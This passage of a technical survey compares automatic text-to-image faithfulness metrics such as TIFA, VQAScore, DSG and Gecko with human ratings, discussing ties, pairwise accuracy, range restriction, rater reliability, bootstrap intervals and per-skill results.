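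Studies of image metrics have measured agreement both across prompts and within a single prompt. *GenAI-Bench* draws its pairs from all images, whatever their prompts. Wiles and colleagues report computing the correlation separately for each generator and then averaging the results. Each generator made one image per prompt, so this correlation only compares images from different prompts. Perrella and colleagues' blind model did equally well under this kind of grouping, coming third. *TIT-Score* (2025), a study of long prompts, ranks 13 images of each prompt against one another. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier tests for relying on small sets of easily distinguished images from different prompts. Their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, orders images within a prompt.

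### Ties on a five-point scale

The example had no ties, but ratings from 1 to 5 produce many. Statistics based on pairs then need three more counts: Th for pairs tied only in the human ratings, Tm for pairs tied only in the metric's scores, and Thm for pairs tied in both. The usual version of Kendall's correlation for data with ties is

τb = (C − D) / √((C + D + Th)(C + D + Tm))

and Deutsch and colleagues define pairwise accuracy as

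accuracy = (C + Thm) / (C + D + Th + Tm + Thm)

A correctly predicted tie raises accuracy but does not change τb. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, people score six outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which matches all the ties but reverses the order of the last two outputs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is consistent with the human order but misses every tie. Deutsch and colleagues report the values in the last two columns of the table below, and those in the first two follow from the definitions above.

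| Metric | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall τb | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the ties, swaps the last two | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Misses the ties, reverses nothing | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The second metric scores higher on Pearson correlation, the first scores higher on Spearman correlation and accuracy, and their τb values are nearly equal. The second metric can't reach 1 on any of the four measures, even though it puts no pair in the wrong order. A metric that gives finely graded scores has the same limit when people rate on a coarse scale.

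Whether the second metric should rank lower depends on what the ties mean. Deutsch and colleagues used ratings from expert translators who marked each error, and most ties were between translations with no errors. Gao and colleagues caution that ties on a 1–5 scale may be less trustworthy. Two images rated 5 probably both match the prompt, but two rated 3 may have quite different faults. A metric that scores them differently may be detecting a real difference that the scale is too coarse to record.

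Plain accuracy marks a pair of images as wrong when people rate them equally but the metric does not. This penalizes metrics such as VQAScore, which return probabilities and almost never give two images exactly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε and chooses the ε that gives the highest accuracy. For example, if people rate three images 5, 5 and 3 and a metric gives them 0.91, 0.90 and 0.60, the metric gets two of the three pairs right under plain accuracy. With ε at 0.01, the first two scores count as a tie and the metric gets all three pairs right.

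One drawback of the procedure is that it picks ε on the same data it then uses to evaluate the metric. The best value can also change a lot between datasets with different shares of ties. Perrella and colleagues also showed that the procedure favours metrics with continuous scores, because a small change in ε can fit their ties closely to the human ones. They added tiny random noise to the whole-number scores of GEMBA-MQM, which put equal scores in a random order and couldn't have improved the metric. Yet on test data without human ties, the noisy version would have ranked second and the original second to last. Choosing ε on separate data didn't solve the problem.

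Calibrated accuracy may therefore favour VQAScore somewhat over DSG in *GenAI-Bench*'s comparison. This can't fully explain VQAScore's lead, since VQAScore also came first on Pearson and Kendall.

Accuracy also has no fixed baseline for an uninformative metric. On one English-to-German dataset where the human ratings were tied for 53% of the pairs, a metric that gave every translation the same score had an accuracy of 0.534, and the best real metric reached 0.605. An accuracy of 0.60 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of ties.

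Ties cause another problem for within-prompt correlations. If a metric gives all images of a prompt the same score, the correlation is undefined, and researchers often drop that prompt from the average. A metric can benefit from this by giving tied scores where its ranking would be unreliable. Deutsch and colleagues found a case in which the correlation was defined for 773 sentences with the metric MaTESe and for 1,133 with Metric-X. MaTESe had the higher average, 0.281 to 0.270, but Metric-X averaged 0.296 on the 773 sentences where MaTESe's correlation was defined. Question-based metrics are prone to this problem because several images of a simple prompt can easily all get the maximum score. Pairwise accuracy is still defined when all the scores are tied, and Saxon and colleagues count the undefined correlation as zero.

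Some studies avoid human ties. *TIT-Score* computes accuracy over 12,832 pairs in which people preferred one image. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark of prompts with logical constraints, treats each image as correct or incorrect. It reports the point-biserial correlation, which is Pearson's correlation when one variable has only two values, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

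### Scoring an image, choosing between two, ranking generators

Wiles and colleagues test metrics on three tasks. In the first, they correlate a metric's scores for single images with the human ratings. In the second, they use the metric to choose between two generators' images of the same prompt, and count how often its choice matches the one people made when comparing the images side by side.

The third task, ranking generators, applies the same Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the metric's scores as to the human ratings. For each prompt, the test takes the difference between the two generators' scores. It ranks these differences by size, ignoring their sign, and adds up the ranks separately for the prompts that favour each generator. If neither generator is better, the two sums should be similar. If chance would produce sums at least this unequal less than once in a thousand times, the generator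 with the higher average counts as better. Otherwise the pair has no significant difference. A metric passes if its result for the pair matches the one from human ratings.

A metric can be good at identifying the better image for each prompt but bad at ranking generators overall, or the reverse. Wiles and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary generators and three prompts. Generator A is far better than generator B on the first prompt and very slightly worse on the other two, so it is better overall. One metric gives A scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and gives B 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8. It scores the better image higher on every prompt, but B has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.10. Another metric gives A 0.8, 0.7 and 0.72 and gives B 0.1, 0.69 and 0.71. It ranks the generators correctly, with averages of 0.74 for A and 0.50 for B, but scores the worse image higher on two of the three prompts.

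In a similar case from their data, TIFA had a Spearman correlation of 0.32 with the 1–5 ratings on the skill-based prompts, while CLIP had only 0.18. But CLIP matched people's choices between two images 67% of the time, and TIFA 53%. Ties probably hurt TIFA, since it can't rank two images with the same share of correct answers. On the resampled prompts, TIFA matched people only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. CLIP ranked generators poorly, however, and picked the wrong winner in two of the six pairs.

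A metric's high agreement with people on ranking generators is also weak evidence that it will agree with them on individual pairs of images. *WeGenBench* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.91 between human and automatic rankings of 16 generators, for its best method of scoring faithfulness. The same method had an AUC of only 0.75 on pairs of images. Ranking generators involves averaging scores over many prompts, which removes much of the error that affects an individual comparison.

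A fixed cutoff such as p < 0.001 also discards information, because a metric that just misses the cutoff fails in the same way as one that misses it by a lot. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the WMT competitions of 2024 and 2025 used soft pairwise accuracy as an official statistic for ranking systems. This statistic compares the p-values from the metric's scores with those from human scores, so a near miss is penalized only slightly.

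### Agreement among images that are all good

A correlation also depends on how much the images differ. Suppose that a metric's score equals an image's true quality plus a random error. If σq is the standard deviation of quality across the images and σe that of the errors, then the correlation between score and quality is

r = σq / √(σq² + σe²)

If a metric's errors have a standard deviation of half a rating point, its correlation with the ratings (r) is 0.89 when image quality has a standard deviation of one point. When the standard deviation of quality is only a quarter of a point, r falls to 0.45, although the metric is just as accurate. Statisticians call this range restriction.

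*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas et al., 2024) measured the drop on English-to-German translations. It first pooled all the translations, then compared only translations of the same sentence, and finally kept only sentences whose translations all lacked major errors. The table shows Spearman correlations for five of the paper's metrics, on samples of equal size.

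| Metric | Pooled | Same sentence | Same sentence, all good |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

XCOMET-XL has the highest pooled figure of the five, but GEMBA-MQM is well ahead of it among good translations. BLEU, an old metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, does better when the comparison is within a single sentence. Ties and the narrow range would lower the figures in the last column anyway, so they don't prove that the metrics judge good translations less accurately. Still, anyone choosing among good candidates with a metric has to work with that lower agreement. The problem grows as generators improve and more of their images get ratings near the top of the scale.

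### The limit set by rater disagreement

Even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with ratings that contain random error. If the ratings have reliability R, meaning the share of their variance that isn't error, the highest correlation to expect is √R. Averaging k raters helps. Treating Krippendorff's alpha as the reliability of a single rater gives a rough estimate for the average:

R = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

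For *GenAI-Bench*'s image ratings, with three raters and an alpha of 0.72, R is 0.89 and the ceiling is about 0.94. For TIFA160, with two raters and an alpha of 0.67, the ceiling is about 0.90. But these alphas are also pooled across prompts, and differences between prompts raise them as they raise a metric's correlation. Among images of one prompt, the ratings differ less but the raters' errors are just as large, so the ceiling must be lower, though studies rarely report it.

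Scoring human raters on the same test gives a more direct comparison, but the result depends on the statistic. DiIanni and Deutsch ranked extra rounds of human ratings for English-to-German translations as if they were metrics. The human ratings came fifth and eighth by tie-calibrated accuracy, behind several automatic metrics, but first and second by the correlation of differences. Accuracy counts small differences as much as large ones, and two careful raters are most likely to disagree on the small ones.

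On Gecko's reliable prompts, average 1–5 ratings of the images predicted about 71% of side-by-side choices. The Gecko metric, running on Google's Gemini Flash, predicted 74% on the resampled part and 80% on the skill-based part. The coarse 1–5 scale leaves many images tied, so the metric's higher figures don't show that it judges images better than people do.

### Confidence intervals resampled by prompt

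An agreement figure also depends on which prompts are in the test. The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate how much it varies. For a test with 160 prompts, one draws 160 prompts at random from the set, allowing repeats, keeps all the images and ratings for each prompt drawn, and recomputes the statistic. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

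Drawing whole prompts rather than single images matters because images of one prompt share its difficulty and often its errors. TIFA160 has 800 images but only 160 prompts. If the five images of each prompt always rose and fell together, they would carry no more information than one, and an interval that treated them as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The true factor is smaller but cannot be known in advance.

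To compare two metrics, researchers should compute the difference in their agreement with the ratings on each resample, since both metrics benefit from the same easy prompts. Gao and colleagues use a permutation test, which decides at random, for each output, whether to swap the two metrics' scores. The test then counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one.

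### Which statistic for which use

When a metric is used to choose among several images generated from the same prompt, the relevant figures are its within-prompt pairwise accuracy on pairs where people saw a difference and the share of pairs they rated as tied. The test images should be about as similar in quality as the candidates will be. Pairwise accuracy still weights all pairs equally, whereas best-of-n selection depends mostly on the images with the highest scores.

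When a metric's score is used to train a generator, the size of the score difference between two images can matter as well as which image scores higher. For pairs of images made from the same prompt, the Pearson correlation between metric differences and rating differences takes both into account, provided someone checks for outliers.

To rank generators, a developer needs to know how often the metric and the human ratings lead to the same significant result. Correlating each generator's average metric score with its average human rating is acceptable if there are many generators, but in Gecko the correlation would rest on only four points, one per generator.

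Pooled agreement is the right choice when scores have to be comparable across prompts. A company that discards every image below 0.5, for example, needs a metric that gives low scores to bad images whatever the prompt. Pearson suits this use if people will read the score as a rating, and AUC suits it if the score only has to separate acceptable images from unacceptable ones. Comparing the metric's agreement with that of a model given only the prompt would show how much of the agreement comes from prompt difficulty.

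## How metrics compare on ordinary images

In each of the three human studies, the researchers' own newest metric ranked first. TIFA led on TIFA160 in 2023, VQAScore on GenAI-Bench in 2024, and the Gecko metric on Gecko's prompts in 2025. All three studies found plain CLIP weak at scoring single images, but the same metric's result can differ greatly between studies.

### TIFA160 and GenAI-Bench

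On TIFA160, TIFA had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings, and CLIPScore had 0.33. Hu and colleagues also had a model write a caption for each image, then compared the caption with the prompt using four different formulas, the best of which reached 0.34. The images came from generators of 2021 and 2022, which often failed to show every object in a prompt.

This comparison left out scorers trained on human preferences. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) lists one of them, ImageReward, at 0.62 on TIFA160, slightly above TIFA. ImageReward came out in the same year as TIFA, so TIFA's wide lead partly reflects which metrics Hu and colleagues chose to compare it with.

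*GenAI-Bench* uses harder prompts and newer generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. The table gives results on its images for six of the ten metrics.

| Metric | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 64.1% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| PickScore | 57.1% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ImageReward | 56.6% | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| DSG | 54.6% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| CLIPScore | 50.8% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
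| HPS v2 | 49.6% | 0.14 | 0.10 |

These figures pool the images from all prompts, and the accuracy includes calibrated ties, so 50% is not the chance level. VQAScore is well ahead on every statistic. On the videos, *GenAI-Bench* averages VQAScore over the frames, and VQAScore's lead over ImageReward shrinks to about three points (63.2% against 60.0%).

HPS v2 comes last even though its developers trained it on human choices. Pooling puts preference-trained scorers at a disadvantage, but that can't fully explain the result, because PickScore is also preference-trained and does much better.

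### How the Gecko metric works

Wiles and colleagues built the Gecko metric by changing TIFA in three places.

A language model that writes questions for a whole prompt at once may skip parts of it, especially if the prompt is long. Gecko's first change is to have the model number each word or phrase that an image could show. In "A red colored dog", for example, "red colored" is item 1 and "dog" is item 2. The model then writes a question and answer for every item.

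Language models also invent questions about things the prompt never mentions. Gecko therefore has a second model score each question and answer from 0 to 1 for consistency with the prompt, and drops those that score below 0.005. Wiles and colleagues chose this cutoff after inspecting low-scoring questions and finding that those below it were typically invented.

The third change is to use the backend's probabilities, as VQAScore does, and not only its top answer. Gecko computes

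Gecko = (1/N) × Σ (s for the correct answer / sum of s over all possible answers)

where s is the backend's score for an answer. If the backend gives "yes" 0.55 and "no" 0.45 for "Is the cube red?", TIFA adds 1 for that question and Gecko adds 0.55. (Wiles and colleagues define s as a negative log-likelihood, but that would favour unlikely answers, so s presumably rises with the probability.)

None of this guarantees that the questions test binding. The careless question list for the cube prompt covers every important word, yet the swapped picture gets a perfect score on it. Gecko also doesn't use the scene graph that DSG uses to attach attributes to objects and to discount questions about missing objects.

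Wiles and colleagues added the three changes to TIFA one at a time. The table gives the Pearson correlation with each kind of human rating. In each cell, the first figure is for the resampled prompts and the second for the skill-based ones.

| Version | Word-level marking | 1–5 rating | Human answers to DSG questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 0.21 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.39 |
| + coverage | 0.28 / 0.41 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.32 / 0.40 |
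| + probabilities | 0.32 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.37 | 0.37 / 0.41 |
| + filtering | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.46 |

Averaged over the six figures, filtering adds about 0.065, probabilities add 0.04 and coverage adds 0.03. Coverage helps mostly on the resampled prompts, which include the long ones. Filtering might add less if a better model generated the questions. Google's PaLM-2 generated them here, whereas nearly all of GPT-3's questions in the original TIFA were reasonable after filtering.

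### Gecko's results by template

The next table compares eight metrics on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and Imagen, which date from 2022 to 2024. The first three columns are Spearman correlations. The last is the share of side-by-side choices that the metric predicted. As before, each cell gives the result for the resampled prompts first and the skill-based prompts second.

| Metric | Word-level marking | 1–5 rating | Human answers to DSG questions | Side-by-side choice |
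|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA (PaLM-2, PaLI) | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.28 / 0.39 | 42% / 53% |
| DSG (PaLM-2, PaLI) | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 50% / 58% |
| Gecko (PaLM-2, PaLI) | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 62% / 75% |
| Gecko (Gemini Flash) | 0.43 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.56 | 72% / 79% |
| VQAScore (Gemini Flash) | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.49 | 73% / 77% |
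| VNLI | 0.37 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 54% / 73% |
| PyramidCLIP | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.26 / 0.23 | 64% / 71% |
| CLIP | 0.14 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.26 | 54% / 67% |

The first three rows are the fairest test of the question-based methods, because all three use PaLM-2 to write questions and PaLI, another Google model, to answer them. Gecko beats DSG in every column except one, where they tie, and DSG nearly always beats TIFA by a wide margin. DSG's correlation with people's answers to DSG questions is only 0.42 and 0.45, even though it has PaLI answer the same kind of questions, so much of its error probably comes from PaLI's answers.

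When both use Gemini Flash, Gecko and VQAScore perform similarly. Gecko's correlations are higher by 0.01 to 0.07. On side-by-side choices, VQAScore is ahead by 0.9 points on the resampled prompts (at most 54 of 6,000 comparisons), and Gecko is ahead by 2.3 points on the skill-based prompts. The paper's text reverses these two results. Gecko's practical advantage, like DSG's, is that it lists the questions an image failed.

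VNLI is a vision-language model trained specifically to judge whether a text matches an image. Its training data included COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that also supplied some of the resampled prompts. Even so, it doesn't beat VQAScore in any column.

The CLIP variants do much better in the last column than in the others. On the resampled prompts, PyramidCLIP correlates with 1–5 ratings far less than DSG does (0.27 against 0.47), yet it predicts 64% of people's choices between two images, while DSG predicts only 50%. Ties lower DSG's accuracy here, as they do TIFA's. CLIP's scores also depend on the subject and style of the prompt, which lowers a correlation computed over many prompts but largely cancels out when two images of the same prompt are compared. Someone who knew only the correlations would discard PyramidCLIP, although it picks the better of two images more often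 than Gecko with PaLI does on the resampled prompts.

Plain CLIP is also at a disadvantage on those prompts because it accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wiles and colleagues had to cut off the end of the longest prompts, some of which run to 570 characters.

### How much depends on the backend

Hu and colleagues ran TIFA with five backends on the same questions. The correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.49 with ViLT to 0.60 with mPLUG. The backends ranked in the same order by how often they matched people's answers to a sample of the questions, from 76% for ViLT to 85% for mPLUG. Hu and colleagues recommended mPLUG partly because of its correlation with the ratings, so 0.60, the best of five results on one dataset, is a little optimistic as a forecast for new images.

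TIFA's correlation on TIFA160 fell further, to 0.43, in Wiles and colleagues' comparison, where PaLM wrote the questions and PaLI answered them. That is lower than Hu and colleagues found with any of their five backends. The cause is more likely the questions than the backend, because DSG reached 0.57 and Gecko 0.64 with the same two models. The large gain from filtering PaLM-2's questions in Gecko also fits this explanation.

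TIFA's correlation drops again on Gecko's resampled prompts, to between 0.26 and 0.34 depending on the template. Long prompts can't fully explain the drop, because TIFA's correlation is only 0.32 to 0.39 on the skill-based prompts, which are generally shorter.

*Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main methods more cleanly, by running both on TIFA160 with the same five open vision-language models. Each model wrote and answered its own multiple-choice questions, as in TIFA, and was also used to compute VQAScore. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

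| Model | Questions | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.587 | 0.543 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.579 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.603 | 0.695 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0.607 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.658 | 0.746 |

Changing the backend model shifts the question-based result by 0.08 and the VQAScore result by 0.20, probably because questions break the task into steps that even a weaker model can manage, while VQAScore requires the model to handle the whole prompt at once. VQAScore has the higher Spearman correlation with four of the five models. It has the higher Kendall correlation with only three, because the question-based method scores higher with Llama (0.463 against 0.437).

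A claim that "VQAScore agrees with people better than TIFA" is therefore incomplete unless it names the models. With Molmo, the ranking reverses.

### Researchers testing their own metrics

In all three studies, the people who designed the metric also collected the data and ran the competing metrics. This could bias the comparison even if they did nothing improper, because they know their own method best, can adjust it until it works, and have to choose a backend for every competitor.

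DSG's result on *GenAI-Bench*, for example, comes from running it on CLIP-FlanT5, VQAScore's own backend. This seems fair because both metrics then use the same model, but Lin and colleagues had earlier compared the two metrics on three backends using Winoground. That test uses pairs of images and captions that contain the same things in different arrangements. A metric gets credit only for matching both images and both captions correctly, which guessing would achieve 16.7% of the time.

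| Backend | DSG | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 14.0% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.5% | 29.8% |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 9.8% | 46.0% |

VQAScore outperforms DSG with all three models, so its advantage on this test is real. But CLIP-FlanT5 gives the best result for VQAScore and the worst for DSG, so the 9.5-point gap on *GenAI-Bench* may be wider than it would have been with another shared model.

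Lin and colleagues' results on TIFA160 raise a similar doubt. In their test, DSG with LLaVA-1.5 had a pairwise accuracy of 54.3%, about the same as CLIPScore's 54.1%. With PaLI, however, DSG's Spearman correlation on this dataset was far above CLIPScore's. LLaVA-1.5 may be a particularly bad choice for yes/no questions, since on Winoground it answered "yes" to 80% of the DSG questions whose correct answer was "no". VQAScore is less vulnerable to this bias, because a model that nearly always answers "yes" can still give "yes" a higher probability for the better image.

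Researchers can introduce the same problem when they test other people's metrics. Chen and colleagues report that all five of their models beat the existing question-based metrics when answering questions. Their table lists TIFA at 0.46, with InstructBLIP as the backend. If they had used the original figure of 0.60, Llama and Molmo would have scored below it, and only Qwen3-VL-32B would have beaten Gecko's 0.64.

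Other groups have repeated some of these tests, which is the best answer to the objection, and VQAScore did well in them. Lin and colleagues reported a pairwise accuracy of 71.2% on TIFA160. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got 71.6% in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, where they were promoting a rival metric. Chen and colleagues measured VQAScore's Spearman correlation at 0.71. Marjit and colleagues list 0.70, though they reused published figures where they could. Wiles and colleagues found VQAScore the strongest competitor to Gecko on their own data, and they ran it with a backend that Lin and colleagues hadn't chosen.

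TIFA has held up less well, falling to 0.43. The Gecko metric is harder to judge because Zhou, Chen and Marjit and their colleagues all left it out of their comparisons, though Wiles and colleagues tested it on both TIFA160 and their own prompts.

Repeating a test on TIFA160 guards against mistakes and favouritism by the original researchers, but it can't show whether a metric works on other images, because every test uses images from the same five old generators. Even simple metrics don't reproduce exactly. Using the same version of CLIP, Hu and colleagues reported 0.33 for CLIPScore, while Chen and colleagues, who took the images and ratings from Cho and colleagues' work, reported 0.28. A difference of 0.05 between metrics in different papers therefore means little.

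### Trained evaluators and newer judges

Several groups have since trained vision-language models to score generated images. Marjit and colleagues trained theirs, DynEval, without any human ratings. They had Qwen3-VL-235B write questions about 250,000 images and score each answer from 1 to 5, then trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, to imitate it. The table gives Spearman correlations from their paper for two of the three human studies.

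| Metric | TIFA160 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DynEval-4B | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| FGA-BLIP2 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GenEval 2 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ImageReward | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| PickScore | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| HPS v2 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| CLIPScore | 0.30 | 0.17 |

FGA-BLIP2 was trained on about 40,000 human-annotated images. GenEval 2 is a recent question-based metric that uses probabilities, here with an 8-billion-parameter backend. It and five other recent evaluators in the paper score below VQAScore on both datasets. But GenEval 2 scores well above VQAScore on some other datasets, including RichHF, another set of human ratings, where it reaches 0.63 against 0.48.

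DynEval reaches 0.80 on TIFA160, not far below the ceiling of about 0.90 implied by disagreement between the raters. The best result on *GenAI-Bench* is 0.59, much further below its ceiling of about 0.94. DynEval's faithfulness questions also include checks for distortions such as fused or floating objects, although Hu and colleagues told their raters to ignore image quality. This mismatch did little harm, which suggests that distortions and missing objects often occurred together in the older generators' images. The same checks could lower the metric's agreement with raters on images that are faithful but slightly malformed.

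Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-Reward on pairs of images from ImageReward's data, plus 70,000 pairs made from near matches. The 4.2-billion-parameter model reached a pairwise accuracy of 71.3% on TIFA160, about the same as VQAScore's 71.6% and higher than the 67.3% that Lin and colleagues found for ImageReward. It took 0.35 seconds per image, compared with 2.81 for VQAScore. On MJ-Bench, which tests metrics on choosing between two images for the same prompt, LLaVA-Reward's accuracy was 66.1% and VQAScore's was 63.2%.

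Metrics may not need special training. Qwen3-VL-32B, which Chen and colleagues used without further training, reached 0.746 with the VQAScore formula, close to FGA-BLIP2's 0.76. Chen and colleagues also used *GenAI-Bench*, but only to check whether their method ranked generators in the same order, so that check provides no figure for single images.

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation in recent work, for Q-Judger, a metric trained on more than 130,000 images scored by 80 art-school graduates. Its Spearman correlation with experts is 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. These figures measure how well it ranks 18 generators by their average scores, which is much easier than scoring single images, so they can't be compared with DynEval's 0.80. They also cover aesthetics and creativity, and for faithfulness alone the correlations are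 0.89 and 0.86. Q-Judger's test includes generators from 2026, such as GPT Image 2, while the three human studies include only models from 2024 or earlier.

Of these newer metrics, DynEval has results on both TIFA160 and *GenAI-Bench*, while LLaVA-Reward and Chen and colleagues' judges have results only on TIFA160. The evidence for Q-Judger comes from its developers' own ratings. None of the four papers reports a test on Gecko, the only one of the three sets of ratings that would show whether a metric's lead holds when the template changes.

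A metric can also get better at predicting human choices while getting worse at checking what is in the picture. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from. On ImageReward's test data, preference training raised accuracy at predicting which image people preferred from 56.6% to 66.8%. Su and colleagues then gave both models a single image with a correct and an incorrect description, so that the image's attractiveness couldn't affect the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the correct description 89.4% of the time, and HPSv3 76.5%.

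## Agreement on binding, relations and counting

A metric can agree well with people overall and still miss one kind of error completely. Suppose people choose the better image in each of 1,000 pairs, and in 100 of those pairs the images differ only in which object has which colour. A metric that matches people on 75% of the other 900 pairs and guesses on these 100 will match them on about 725 pairs, or 72.5%. That is 2.5 points below 75%, a smaller drop than a change of backend often causes.

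Reporting results by skill helps only if the images in each category differ in that skill. If the prompt is "a green bench and a red car" and the generator leaves out the car, people will give the image a low rating, and so will a metric that checks only whether there is a car. With enough images like that, the metric would correlate fairly well with human ratings in the "colour" category even though it doesn't check colour.

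### Two breakdowns by skill

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 metrics on 2,400 images from *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), an enlarged version of T2I-CompBench. The benchmark's developers had selected 25 prompts from each of eight categories and made two images per prompt with each of six generators, for a total of 300 images per category. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each image from 1 to 5.

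The table gives Spearman correlations for nine of the metrics. "2D" covers relations such as left of, above and near, and "3D" covers in front of and behind. "Actions" covers what the benchmark calls non-spatial relations, such as a man holding a guitar. "Complex" prompts combine several skills.

| Metric | Colour | Shape | Texture | 2D | 3D | Actions | Counting | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
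| DA Score | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| TIFA | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| B-VQA | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DSG | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
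| HPS | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The other three are BLIP-2, which does about as well as CLIPScore in most categories, and two metrics that score the image without the prompt. Neither of those two exceeds 0.20 in any category, so how attractive an image is explains little of these ratings.

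No metric leads in all eight categories. VQAScore and ImageReward come closest, each placing in the top three in six of them. Many of the leads are too small to trust. For example, if all 300 counting images were independent, the 95% interval around TIFA's 0.53 would run from about 0.44 to 0.60, a range that includes the values for six other metrics. The true interval is wider because the images come from only 25 prompts.

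*GenAI-Bench* has a similar breakdown for its own images. The figures below are pairwise accuracies with calibrated ties, in percent.

| Metric | Attributes | Spatial relations | Actions | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore (GPT-4o) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 64.0 |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5) | 63.8 | 64.5 | 63.7 | 59.2 |
| VQAScore (InstructBLIP) | 60.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 56.8 |
| B-VQA | 58.9 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 55.3 |
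| PickScore | 57.7 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 56.4 |
| ImageReward | 55.8 | 58.3 | 57.2 | 56.3 |
| CLIPScore | 46.8 | 49.3 | 47.9 | 50.6 |

### Binding

Metrics differ most on colour. DA Score, the best of the 12, uses questions that pair an entity with its attribute. For the prompt about a red cube and two blue balls, the questions would be about a red cube and about blue balls, and an image with the colours swapped would fail both. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPS, which all compare one vector for the text with one for the image, have the lowest agreement, at 0.22 to 0.28. *WeGenBench* illustrates the failure behind such low values with an image that gets a high CLIPScore even though two subjects' colours are swapped.

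B-VQA also keeps each attribute with its object. It puts the phrases of the prompt to BLIP, an older vision-language model, one at a time, and multiplies the probabilities of "yes":

B-VQA = P("yes" | image, "a green bench?") × P("yes" | image, "a red car?")

Because of the multiplication, one wrong colour sinks the whole score. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, where an average would give 0.5.

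*T2I-CompBench++* also tested asking BLIP a single question containing the whole prompt. The Spearman correlation was 0.62 on colour, against 0.80 with separate questions, and 0.58 against 0.70 on texture. BLIP is a weak model by later standards, so this result may not count against VQAScore, which also asks only one question. Chen and colleagues' comparison on TIFA160 likewise suggested that splitting the prompt helps most when the backend can't handle the whole prompt at once.

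That 0.80 is hard to reconcile with the 0.61 that Kasaei and colleagues report for B-VQA on colour, using the benchmark's own images and ratings. The two papers' B-VQA figures for shape and texture agree to within 0.01, but their CLIPScore figures for shape differ, with 0.08 in one and 0.29 in the other. If the higher B-VQA figure for colour is right, B-VQA beats DA Score there. It's therefore unclear which of the good colour metrics is best, though both papers put CLIPScore lower, at 0.28.

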